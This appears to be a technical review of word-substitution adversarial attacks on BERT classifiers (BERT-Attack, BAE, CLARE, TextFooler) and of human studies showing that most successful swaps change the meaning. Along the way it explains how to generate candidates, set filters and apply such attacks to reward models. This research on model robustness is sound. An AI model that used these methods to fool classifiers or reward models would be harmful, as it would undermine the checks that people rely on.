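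The attacker next gets candidate substitutes by feeding the text into BERT with nothing masked and taking the K most probable words at each position. BERT is trained to fill in masked words, but Li, Ma and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the original word visible. First, if the attacker masks "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT can't tell that the missing word was "cat", and "dog" fits just as well. With "cat" visible, the predictions at that position stay closer to it. Second, one run of BERT covers the whole text, whereas masking needs a new run for each word.

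The single run generates all the candidates from the original text, so the candidates for the fifth word on the list don't reflect the four swaps already made. Two substitutes that each fit the original sentence may not fit each other.

Rare words need separate treatment because BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 entries, and BERT splits any other word into smaller pieces. If a word has t pieces and BERT predicts K options for each, there are K^t combinations. With K at 48, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592. The attacker ranks these by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and keeps the K combinations with the lowest scores. Replacing split words makes the attack slightly stronger. When Li, Ma and colleagues skipped them, their classifier's accuracy under attack was 7.1% instead of 5.1% on Yelp, and 14.7% instead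 of 11.9% when they attacked the longer sentence in MultiNLI pairs.

The attacker then discards stop words and, on sentiment tasks only, antonyms. It doesn't check parts of speech, because BERT's predictions are assumed to fit the grammar already. It runs the usual greedy search down the ranked list with the remaining candidates and stops as soon as a swap changes the label.

#### The settings behind the name

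The method's description doesn't give values for K and ε. The TextAttack developers got them from the author by correspondence. K is 48 candidates on every dataset, and on most datasets ε limits changes to 40% of the words, which would allow 80 swaps in a 200-word answer. The author called this limit trivial, since most attacks need only a few changes, and said that it mainly saves queries on very hard examples.

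BERT-Attack's sentence-similarity filter is looser than TextFooler's. Li, Ma and colleagues applied it after generating all the altered texts, with a minimum similarity between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the filter can have removed very little on short sentence pairs. TextAttack's version uses 0.2 for every dataset. OpenAttack, another software library, defaults to 36 candidates and a cut-off of 0.3 on the prediction score, so two results reported for "BERT-Attack" may come from rather different attacks.

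### BERT-Attack compared with TextFooler

Li, Ma and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers using the same 1,000-example test sets as Jin and colleagues. In the last two rows, the attacker edits only the second sentence of each pair.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, BERT-Attack | Scorings, TextFooler | Scorings, BERT-Attack |
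|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake News | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 4,403 | 1,558 |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 4.1% | 743 | 273 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1,134 | 454 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 15.4% | 357 | 213 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 18.5% | 12.4% | 60 | 16 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 78 | 19 |

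BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler did, and on SNLI it lowered accuracy less. Its larger advantage is that it changes fewer words, about six per Yelp review against TextFooler's 20. On the three datasets with long texts, it needed about two scorings per word against TextFooler's five, so an attack on a 200-word answer would take around 400 scorings. It was also faster, taking 16.0 seconds per IMDB review against TextFooler's 42.4. However, TextAttack's documentation warns that its own version of BERT-Attack is "super slow" and suggests using fewer candidates.

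Three people judged 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, IMDB and MultiNLI. On IMDB, they labelled 91% of the originals and 85% of the altered reviews correctly, and the average grammar rating fell from 3.9 to 3.7 out of 5. On MultiNLI, correct labels fell from 90% to 70%. Li, Ma and colleagues explain that the two sentences in a pair share many words, so changing a shared word makes the relation harder to judge. But a substitution that leads people to the wrong answer is hardly a fair test of a classifier. Other classifiers labelled 43% to 60% of the altered MultiNLI examples correctly, compared with 71% to 87% of the altered IMDB reviews, which suggests that many of the MultiNLI edits may have changed the correct answer.

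The published examples show how a fluent edit can alter a claim. In "Some rooms have balconies", BERT-Attack replaced "some" with "many". The new sentence is fluent and the classifier's label changed, but the sentence now means that more rooms have balconies. The same swap would turn "some patients develop a rash" into a different medical claim. One IMDB edit, "story" to "plot", works as well as any synonym. Another turned "highly recommend" into "inordinately recommend", so using the context doesn't always prevent odd wording.

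### BAE, which also inserts words

Garg and Ramakrishnan rank words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and mask the word they want to replace. They run BERT again at each position on the altered text, so later candidates take earlier swaps into account. From the top 50 predictions, they remove stop words and words with a different part of speech. They keep only the candidates for which a sentence encoder scores the new text as at least 0.8 similar to the old one, and choose among these by TextFooler's rule.

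BAE can also insert a word by placing a mask beside an important word and using BERT to fill it. It therefore has four modes. It can replace a word, insert one, do whichever works better at each position, or replace a word and then insert another next to it. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT classifier after each attack. The first four datasets contain reviews labelled by sentiment, and the other three are labelled by opinion polarity (MPQA), whether a sentence is subjective or objective (Subj), and question type (TREC).

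| Attack | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MPQA | Subj | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| TextFooler | 30.0% | 27.0% | 32.0% | 30.7% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 42.8% |
| BAE, replace | 36.0% | 31.0% | 46.0% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 77.2% | 37.2% |
| BAE, insert | 20.0% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 33.5% | 74.6% | 32.2% |
| BAE, replace or insert | 11.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 20.3% | 24.5% | 64.0% | 23.6% |
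| BAE, replace then insert | 14.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 24.3% | 58.5% | 20.2% |

With replacement alone, the masked model did worse than TextFooler on six of the seven datasets, and BAE's lead over TextFooler came from insertion. (Amazon, Yelp and IMDB had only 100 test texts each, so small gaps there mean little.)

Against a recurrent and a convolutional network, the result reversed, and BAE's replacements beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that the BERT classifier resists words proposed by BERT because the two models share most of their parameters. TextFooler may have done worse against the older networks for a similar reason. Both networks used counter-fitted word vectors as input, and TextFooler draws its synonyms from such vectors, so its substitutes would have had vectors close to those of the words they replaced. If so, an attack on a reward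 model should use a masked model from a different family than the reward model. Li, Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they attacked a BERT classifier. Candidates from BERT succeeded about as often as candidates from RoBERTa, a related model trained separately, but changed 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%.

Three annotators preferred BAE's replacements to TextFooler's. Across three datasets, they recognised the original sentiment in 84% to 85% of texts altered by BAE, 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler and 90% to 96% of unaltered texts. They also rated how natural each text looked from 1 to 5, and on one dataset the averages were 3.91 for BAE, 3.17 for TextFooler and 4.26 for the originals.

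TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". BAE's version is fluent, though "enough" is weaker praise than "many". In a restaurant review, BAE changed a "great" server to a "decent" one. Such edits leave a review positive, so its sentiment label is still correct. But an answer with "decent" in place of "great" makes a weaker claim, and a reward model may be right to score it differently.

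### CLARE, which also merges words

CLARE, the attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, adds merging to word replacement and insertion. It covers two neighbouring words with a single mask and fills the mask with one word, which may be one of the original two. Merging "New York" into "York", for example, amounts to deleting "New". Li, Zhang and colleagues allow merges only inside noun phrases, which they found gave more grammatical results.

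For every gap, the candidate set Z holds the words that pass two thresholds, one on fit and one on similarity:

Z = { z : P(z | text with the gap) > k and sim(text, text with z) > ℓ }

P comes from the masked model, a compressed version of RoBERTa, and sim comes from a sentence encoder. The attacker chooses the candidate in Z that most lowers the probability of the correct class. At each position it keeps the best of the three operations, then applies them in order of how much they lower that probability, starting with the largest drop. PWWS orders its substitutions in a similar way, whereas BERT-Attack ranks the words before choosing their replacements. To test how much this difference in ordering matters, Li, Zhang and colleagues restricted CLARE to replacements on AG's News. It succeeded on 66.7% of texts, compared with 63.4% for BERT-Attack.

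They also tried to fix TextFooler by adding GPT-2, a small language model, and keeping only the 20% of TextFooler's candidates that best fit the sentence. All the attacks in the table below targeted a BERT classifier and used the same similarity filter. Before any attack, the average perplexity of the text was 51.5 on Yelp and 62.8 on AG's News.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Words changed | Perplexity | Grammar errors added | Similarity |
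|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| Yelp | TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Yelp | CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| AG's News | TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
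| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| AG's News | CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The GPT-2 rows are good evidence for the contextual view. TextFooler lost more than half of its successes once its synonyms had to fit the sentence. Any filter that removed four out of five candidates would have caused part of that loss, because the attacker would have had fewer substitutes to try. BERT-Attack's results are weaker than in its own paper. Under a shared filter, it succeeded less often than TextFooler on Yelp, so some of its earlier advantage in success rate probably came from looser limits.

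A high success rate alone does not make an attack good. In a further test, Li, Zhang and colleagues sampled words at random instead of requiring them to fit the gap, but kept the similarity filter. Success on AG's News rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, while perplexity nearly doubled. The masked model lowers the success rate because its purpose is to restrict substitutes to words that fit the context.

#### What the judges were told to ignore

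Li, Zhang and colleagues took 300 news texts that both CLARE and TextFooler had attacked successfully and showed each pair of altered versions to five crowd workers. The workers judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56.1% of responses and TextFooler's in 15.8%. For fluency and grammar, they preferred CLARE's version in 42.5% of responses and TextFooler's in 8.9%, and most of the other responses were neutral. They chose the correct topic label for 68.0% of CLARE's texts and 70.1% of TextFooler's, both close to the 71% for the originals.

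The preference on meaning needs a large qualification, because the instructions told workers to ignore differences in numbers and in the names of people, companies and places. CLARE mostly attacks nouns (64% of its replacements on AG's News), and some of those nouns are names. In one baseball report, it changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT". A worker following the instructions would not count the new city against CLARE, but in a factual answer it would be an error.

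Several of CLARE's other edits read well but change what the text claims. Sprint's plan to deliver "live" television became a plan for "cable" television. Wall Street's steps to "address" problems became steps to "eliminate" them. A new server who "did not impact our service" became one who "did not enhance" it, which turns reassurance into mild criticism.

### "This medicine is safe for children"

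Suppose a parent asks whether a child can take a certain medicine, and the answer includes "This medicine is safe for children". If the attacker masks "safe", BERT's input becomes "This medicine is ___ for children", and "unsafe" fits the gap as readily as "suitable" does. People write both sentences about medicines, and the training of a masked language model doesn't reward it for preferring a synonym of the hidden word.

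The reward model then makes things worse, because the attacker keeps whichever candidate lowers the score most. The words and scores below are invented.

| Word in the gap | Effect on the claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| safe (original) | | 3.0 |
| suitable | nearly the same | 2.9 |
| approved | adds a decision by a regulator | 2.7 |
| harmless | nearly the same | 2.2 |
| unsafe | reversed | 0.4 |

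The attacker chooses "unsafe" and records a score drop of 2.6. Under the Bradley-Terry interpretation, the model predicts that people would prefer the original answer about 93% of the time, and they should, because the new answer is false. The 0.8 drop for "harmless" might reveal a weakness, but the attacker passes over it because it is smaller. An accurate reward model lowers the score most for substitutions that reverse the answer's meaning, so the better the model, the more likely a search that doesn't check meaning is to choose them.

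BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place, which should help because BERT's prediction then depends on "safe" as well as on its neighbours. But a model that learned from context may still rank antonyms close to the original, as ordinary word vectors do. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their candidates can be antonyms or irrelevant words.

### Odd errors and smooth ones

Readers can usually spot a wrong-sense synonym without seeing the original, as with "date a doctor" in advice about blood pressure. But "This medicine is unsafe for children" reads normally, so a reader can catch the error only by comparing it with the original or knowing about the medicine.

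The human ratings of BERT-Attack and CLARE support the claim that context gives more natural text, but they are much weaker evidence that the substitutes preserve meaning. Questions about grammar and naturalness reveal the typical mistake of a synonym list, which is a word that doesn't fit the sentence, but not that of a masked model, which is a word that fits but changes the meaning. The same is true of perplexity and counts of grammar errors, the measures on which BERT-Attack and CLARE beat TextFooler most clearly. The readers' other task was to recognise a sentiment or a topic, and a text can keep its topic even when substitutions have made its statements false.

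### Antonym lists

The direct remedy is to remove antonyms from the list of substitutes. BERT-Attack and BAE do this with the synonym resources of Mrkšić and colleagues, who made the counter-fitted vectors, but only on sentiment tasks, where an antonym would obviously flip the label. In other tasks, "unsafe" would remain on the list of substitutes for "safe". An attacker who tests a reward model on factual answers would have to apply the filter to every text.

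Even then, the filter covers only the opposites that someone recorded. A resource that separates "safe" from "unsafe" may have no entry for "untested". It also won't exclude "approved", "many" in place of "some", or one city in place of another, because none of these is an antonym. The filter also brings back a limit that masked models were meant to avoid, because if "cybersecurity" is missing from the word vectors, they can't show which proposed substitutes for it are opposites.

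### Why sentence encoders pass antonyms

The other remedy, a sentence-similarity filter, looks as if it should catch a reversed claim, since it compares whole texts. A simplified encoder shows why it often doesn't. Suppose that the encoder adds up one vector per word, that all the vectors have length 1, and that different words in the sentence point in directions at right angles to each other. If the attacker replaces one word in a text of n words, and the old and new words have cosine c, then the two texts have the similarity

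sim = (n − 1 + c) / n.

In the six-word sentence about medicine, an antonym with c = 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.92. An unrelated word, with c = 0, gives 0.83, which still passes BAE's minimum of 0.8. In a window of 15 words, even a substitute whose vector points in exactly the opposite direction gives 0.87. The unchanged words raise the similarity, and their effect grows with the length of the text.

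Real encoders combine words in more elaborate ways and do filter out some substitutes. On AG's News, removing CLARE's similarity filter raised its success rate only from 79.1% to 82.4%, while the average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.70. But encoders learn largely from how words occur in text, and "safe" and "unsafe" appear in similar contexts. If an encoder rates "unsafe" as closer to "safe" than "harmless" is, any threshold strict enough to reject "unsafe" will also reject "harmless".

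Garg and Ramakrishnan found direct evidence that a text can score high on similarity without keeping the original meaning. Replacing a word and then inserting another gave higher average similarity than replacement alone (0.83 against 0.77 on Amazon reviews, for example), yet annotators found the resulting texts less natural and recognised their sentiment less often. This also casts doubt on a check by Li, Ma and colleagues, who raised K, saw average similarity fall by less than 2%, and concluded that the extra candidates were all reasonable, because the score would have stayed about as steady if some of them had been antonyms.

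BAE's filter was also weaker in practice than its threshold of 0.8 suggests. According to TextAttack, which quotes correspondence with the author, the encoder compared only a 15-word window around the change, and the threshold dropped to 0.1 for texts shorter than 15 words. In BAE's tests, Amazon reviews averaged about ten words, Yelp reviews about 12 and TREC questions about eight, so the 0.8 threshold can't have applied to many of them. It also wouldn't apply to "This medicine is safe for children" on its own.

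### Combining the two sources

Li, Ma and colleagues suggest adding synonym replacement to their attack for short texts, where BERT has little context to work with. An attacker could go further and accept only words that appear in both the synonym list and BERT's suggestions. For "see" in "see a doctor", this should keep "visit" and drop "date". For "safe", the synonym list would exclude "unsafe", even if it fits the context well.

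TextFooler with the GPT-2 filter is close to this combination, and it succeeded on only 34.0% of Yelp reviews and 23.1% of news texts. It still added about one grammar error per text, so combining the filters does not guarantee grammatical edits. The requirement also excludes "cybersecurity" and every other word missing from the synonym source.

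## The case that most successful swaps change the meaning

TextFooler lost more than half of its successes once its synonyms also had to fit the sentence. Sceptics think such drops suggest that both synonym-based and context-aware attacks get much of their success from edits that people would say change the meaning. They argue that a search tries every candidate its filters allow, and that words that change the meaning are more likely to change the output. If so, a high success rate is mostly a sign of loose filters.

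The researchers who designed these attacks tested them with very few human readers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) report in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that the human evaluations of TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE had between two and six participants each. Other researchers have since run larger surveys with harder questions.

### Four ways an edit can fail

In 2020, Morris and colleagues re-examined published attacks. They sorted the constraints on an edit into four kinds and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

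- **Semantics.** The meaning must stay the same, so "a winter's day" fails.
- **Grammaticality.** The edit must not add errors, so "Shall I compares thee" fails.
- **Overlap.** The new text must share most of its characters with the old one, so "5umm3r's day" fails.
- **Non-suspicion.** Readers must not suspect a change. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense but fails, because nobody recorded "gonna" until 1806.

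Which of these matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone who distributes a pirated document doesn't care whether readers notice the edits, as long as the content survives. Keeping the meaning is not always enough. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the sense, but it changes the right answer if the classifier separates modern from early modern English.

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

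Earlier surveys often asked whether two texts were "similar". Morris and colleagues objected that people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning of the original, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average rating of at least 4.

They tested TextFooler against BERT on three sets of reviews, and a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues against a recurrent network. Both attacks choose replacement words using counter-fitted vectors. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated how well each of 100 successful examples preserved the original meaning, seeing the two texts side by side with the differences highlighted. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, so readers were generally unsure whether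 TextFooler preserved the meaning and leaned toward thinking the genetic attack did not.

Morris and colleagues also ran the texts through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. It found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Across both attacks, 38% of the altered texts gained errors, and the total number of errors rose by 39%. Many of the new errors were ones people rarely make. For example, an indefinite article before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the 3,115 altered texts.

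In a third test, workers guessed whether film-review sentences were real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They marked 57% of TextFooler's sentences as altered, and 19% of the untouched ones.

### TFAdjusted, TextFooler with stricter filters

Morris and colleagues then asked how often TextFooler would still succeed if its filters matched readers' judgments. Their version, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search and changes only the constraints.

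They first asked workers, for pairs of words, whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler's released code. They then generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the meaning survey on 100 examples from each. Workers agreed on average that the meaning survived at 0.98, so that became the minimum sentence similarity. Finally, they rejected any edit in which LanguageTool detected a new error.

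| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Readers also found the new examples harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time on MR. On Yelp, the average rating was still just under 4.

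Of the three filters, the word-vector threshold reduced attack success the most. When Morris and colleagues removed it alone, success on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence filter raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

The choice of search mattered far less than the constraints. On MR with TextFooler's loose constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and the greedy search on 91.1%. With the strict constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler had earlier appeared stronger than the genetic attack only because the genetic attack required a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75. Comparing attacks on a reward model under different constraints risks the same mistake.

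### Ratings by source of candidates

Morris and colleagues surveyed only attacks that use word vectors to find substitutes. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, also covered the other main sources of substitutes. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews. Crowd workers then rated whether individual swaps preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 means "somewhat agree". For each attack, they rated 100 swaps as bare word pairs and another 100 inside an 11-word window of text.

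| Attack | Source of candidates | Success, AG's News | Success, Yelp | Rating, words alone | Rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 65.0% | 92.2% | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | masked language model | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

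Workers rated the swaps from WordNet about as highly as TextFooler's without the surrounding text, but lower than TextFooler's with it, as one would expect if WordNet supplies real synonyms in the wrong sense. Swaps from the masked models were rated worst in both tests. BAE's swaps got the lowest ratings, even though it had the strictest sentence filter of the four, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.936.

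In a trial run, many untrained workers accepted "bad" as a replacement for "good", apparently because both fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a note saying that the question was about meaning. Masked models propose such swaps for the same reason, so a survey without the note would probably overstate how well masked-model attacks preserve meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys. They recruited 378 adults and used nine attacks from the TextAttack library against classifiers of film and service reviews. Participants read texts of up to 50 words, labelled each positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well they kept the meaning.

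| Attack | Source of candidates | Correctly labelled by readers | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | word vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | word vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| FGA (genetic search) | word vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| IGA (genetic search) | word vectors | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
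| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| PSO (swarm search) | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

Readers labelled the texts from all four word-vector attacks about as accurately as the originals. On BAE and CLARE their accuracy was 55.4%, which is close to guessing between two labels. Yet fewer readers suspected changes in these texts than in those from TextFooler or PWWS. The masked model's typical error, choosing a word that fits the sentence but changes its meaning, appears here on a large scale.

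BAE's own annotators recognised the sentiment in 84% to 85% of its texts. Part of the gap may arise because Dyrmishi and colleagues ran library versions of the attacks with default settings. They also spread their sample evenly over edit rates up to 40%, so heavily altered texts count for more than they would in normal use. FGA and IGA, by contrast, can change at most 20% of the words. Edit rate was related to suspicion and to the meaning ratings but not to correct labelling, so the label column is safer for comparing sources.

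Synonyms chosen with word vectors look worse on a task that is more sensitive to small changes in meaning. In *AdvExpander* (2020), workers judged whether two questions were duplicates, and their accuracy on TextFooler's examples fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". Such a swap easily turns one question into another, though it rarely turns a good review into a bad one. Answers scored by a reward model are often closer to questions than to reviews in this respect.

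### How few candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the swaps against WordNet. They took 4,140 news texts that a BERT classifier mislabeled after PWWS altered them, and sorted all 26,600 swaps with software that predicts each word's sense. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms of it in a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

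The 75.4% probably includes some swaps that preserve the meaning. The software can pick the wrong sense, and WordNet divides senses so finely that "visit a doctor" would count as a mismatch for "see a doctor". But the readers in Hauser and colleagues' survey were no more lenient, accepting only 13% of PWWS swaps in context.

For the other sources, Chiang and Lee drew 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed in a set of news texts. They sorted the candidates in the same way and also looked for antonyms. The table shows the average number of each type.

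| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Leaving the word visible, as BERT-Attack does, nearly doubled the number of right-sense synonyms but also raised the number of antonyms. An average of 0.09 antonyms per attacked word is about one for every 11 words, which is enough to matter when the attack searches for the most damaging word.

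The last column needs caution. Chiang and Lee call its words mostly unrelated, but they did not ask anyone to judge them, and WordNet leaves out many acceptable substitutes. If a masked model replaced "cybersecurity" with "security", the swap would fall in that column unless WordNet lists the two as synonyms.

### Why the filters let bad swaps through

Constraints are supposed to remove bad candidates, but Chiang and Lee found that one of them, the cosine between counter-fitted vectors, is poor at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. They measured separation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for chance. The cosine scored 0.980 against antonyms and 0.900 or more against random words, but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, because a form such as "recommends"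 lies closer to "recommend" than most true synonyms do.

A word-vector filter should therefore catch antonyms, the masked model's worst error, but miss most of WordNet's errors. Hauser and colleagues measured how success changes when each attack must also meet a lenient minimum cosine of 0.5.

| Attack | AG's News, before | AG's News, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
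| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

Before filtering, all three attacks relied heavily on substitutes whose vectors are far from the original word's. Some of the lost successes may still have been valid, because the filter also removes words missing from its vocabulary.

Sentence encoders were much worse filters. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news text with words of a single type, such as synonyms, antonyms or random common words, and measured the similarity to the original in a 15-word window. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set the minimum similarity around 0.85 or lower. Comparing whole texts instead of windows raised the similarities further, and other encoders gave the same pattern.

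Hauser and colleagues changed TextFooler to compare each new text with the original text instead of the previous altered version. With both thresholds unchanged, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

TFAdjusted can still introduce grammatical errors, because its strict cosine threshold favours other forms of the same word and LanguageTool often misses wrong verb forms. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form in 1,039 news texts that previously had no detected errors, LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. Morris and colleagues had claimed that no TFAdjusted edit could introduce a grammatical error, but this holds only for errors that LanguageTool detects. The example that opens their paper changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which reads well enough but wrongly uses the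 plural in a review of one film.

### How much weight "96% to 99%" can bear

Hauser and colleagues drew the most quoted conclusion in this debate, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody read whole texts to reach that number. They calculated it from the ratings of single swaps, counting an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid:

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ_i p(i) × q^i

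Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of swaps whose average rating reaches the cut-off. At a cut-off of 5, the estimates were about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate generous, since a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to accept them. But the estimate could also be too low. If 24% of swaps are valid and every attack makes three, then 1.4% of attacks contain only valid swaps when those swaps are spread at random, and 24% do when they all fall in the same texts. Some sentences are probably easier to paraphrase than others, so the true share may be well above 4%. The evidence still supports the claim that most successful swaps change the meaning, but the exact percentage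 is uncertain.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of altered test examples for five language tasks, similarly reports that around 90% of the examples from the attacks it tested either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. But 60% to 80% had dropped out before any annotator read them, because they altered too many words or failed to fool other models as well. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the correct label had changed, which leaves between 30% and 50% that passed.

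### Three replies on behalf of the attacks

Defenders can first point out that strict filters reduce the number of valid attacks without eliminating them. TFAdjusted still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of texts, although some of those edits are faulty word forms. Hauser and colleagues, sceptics themselves, think its thresholds are too strict, because their workers accepted many swaps with lower cosines. When the comparison to the source text was corrected and the minimum cosines were 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of news texts and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. With minimums of 0.8 and 0.9, it succeeded on 7.5% and 11.1%.

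The examples that Wang and colleagues' annotators accepted were also hard for stronger models. DeBERTa, the best model they tested, averaged 92.7 on the ordinary tasks but got only 65% of the accepted TextFooler examples and 68% of the accepted BERT-Attack examples right. Wang and colleagues had kept only examples that fooled several models, so these figures show that valid attacks exist but don't measure how common they are.

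A second reply is that no survey can settle which edits are valid, because human raters disagree. They do disagree. In the survey by Morris and colleagues, on average about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer. Wang and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Before filtering, it was 0.24 for TextFooler's MultiNLI examples and 0.05 on another task. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Readers reported grammar errors in 23.7% of BERT-Attack's texts when they saw the texts alone. When they saw texts beside the originals, they said that 55.4% contained new errors, though this was a different group of texts.

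Some evaluations are more favorable. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), readers in one setting found TextFooler's sentences slightly more fluent than the originals. In *PromptRobust* (2023), after the researchers had tuned each attack to preserve meaning, five volunteers accepted at least 85% of the altered prompts from each type of attack they judged. That test covered only 100 prompts, and some of the attacks changed characters instead of words, but it does suggest that careful tuning helps.

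Disagreement among readers makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it doesn't make the attacks valid. An edit that half the readers think changed the meaning is poor evidence that a model made a mistake. In all three surveys that asked directly about meaning, the attacks' standard settings got low average ratings.

The third reply is that flawed examples can still be useful for training, but the results on this conflict. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 examples from TextFooler, or 825 from TFAdjusted, to the 9,595 texts in the MR training set and trained five BERT models on each mixture. Neither set made the models significantly harder to attack. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

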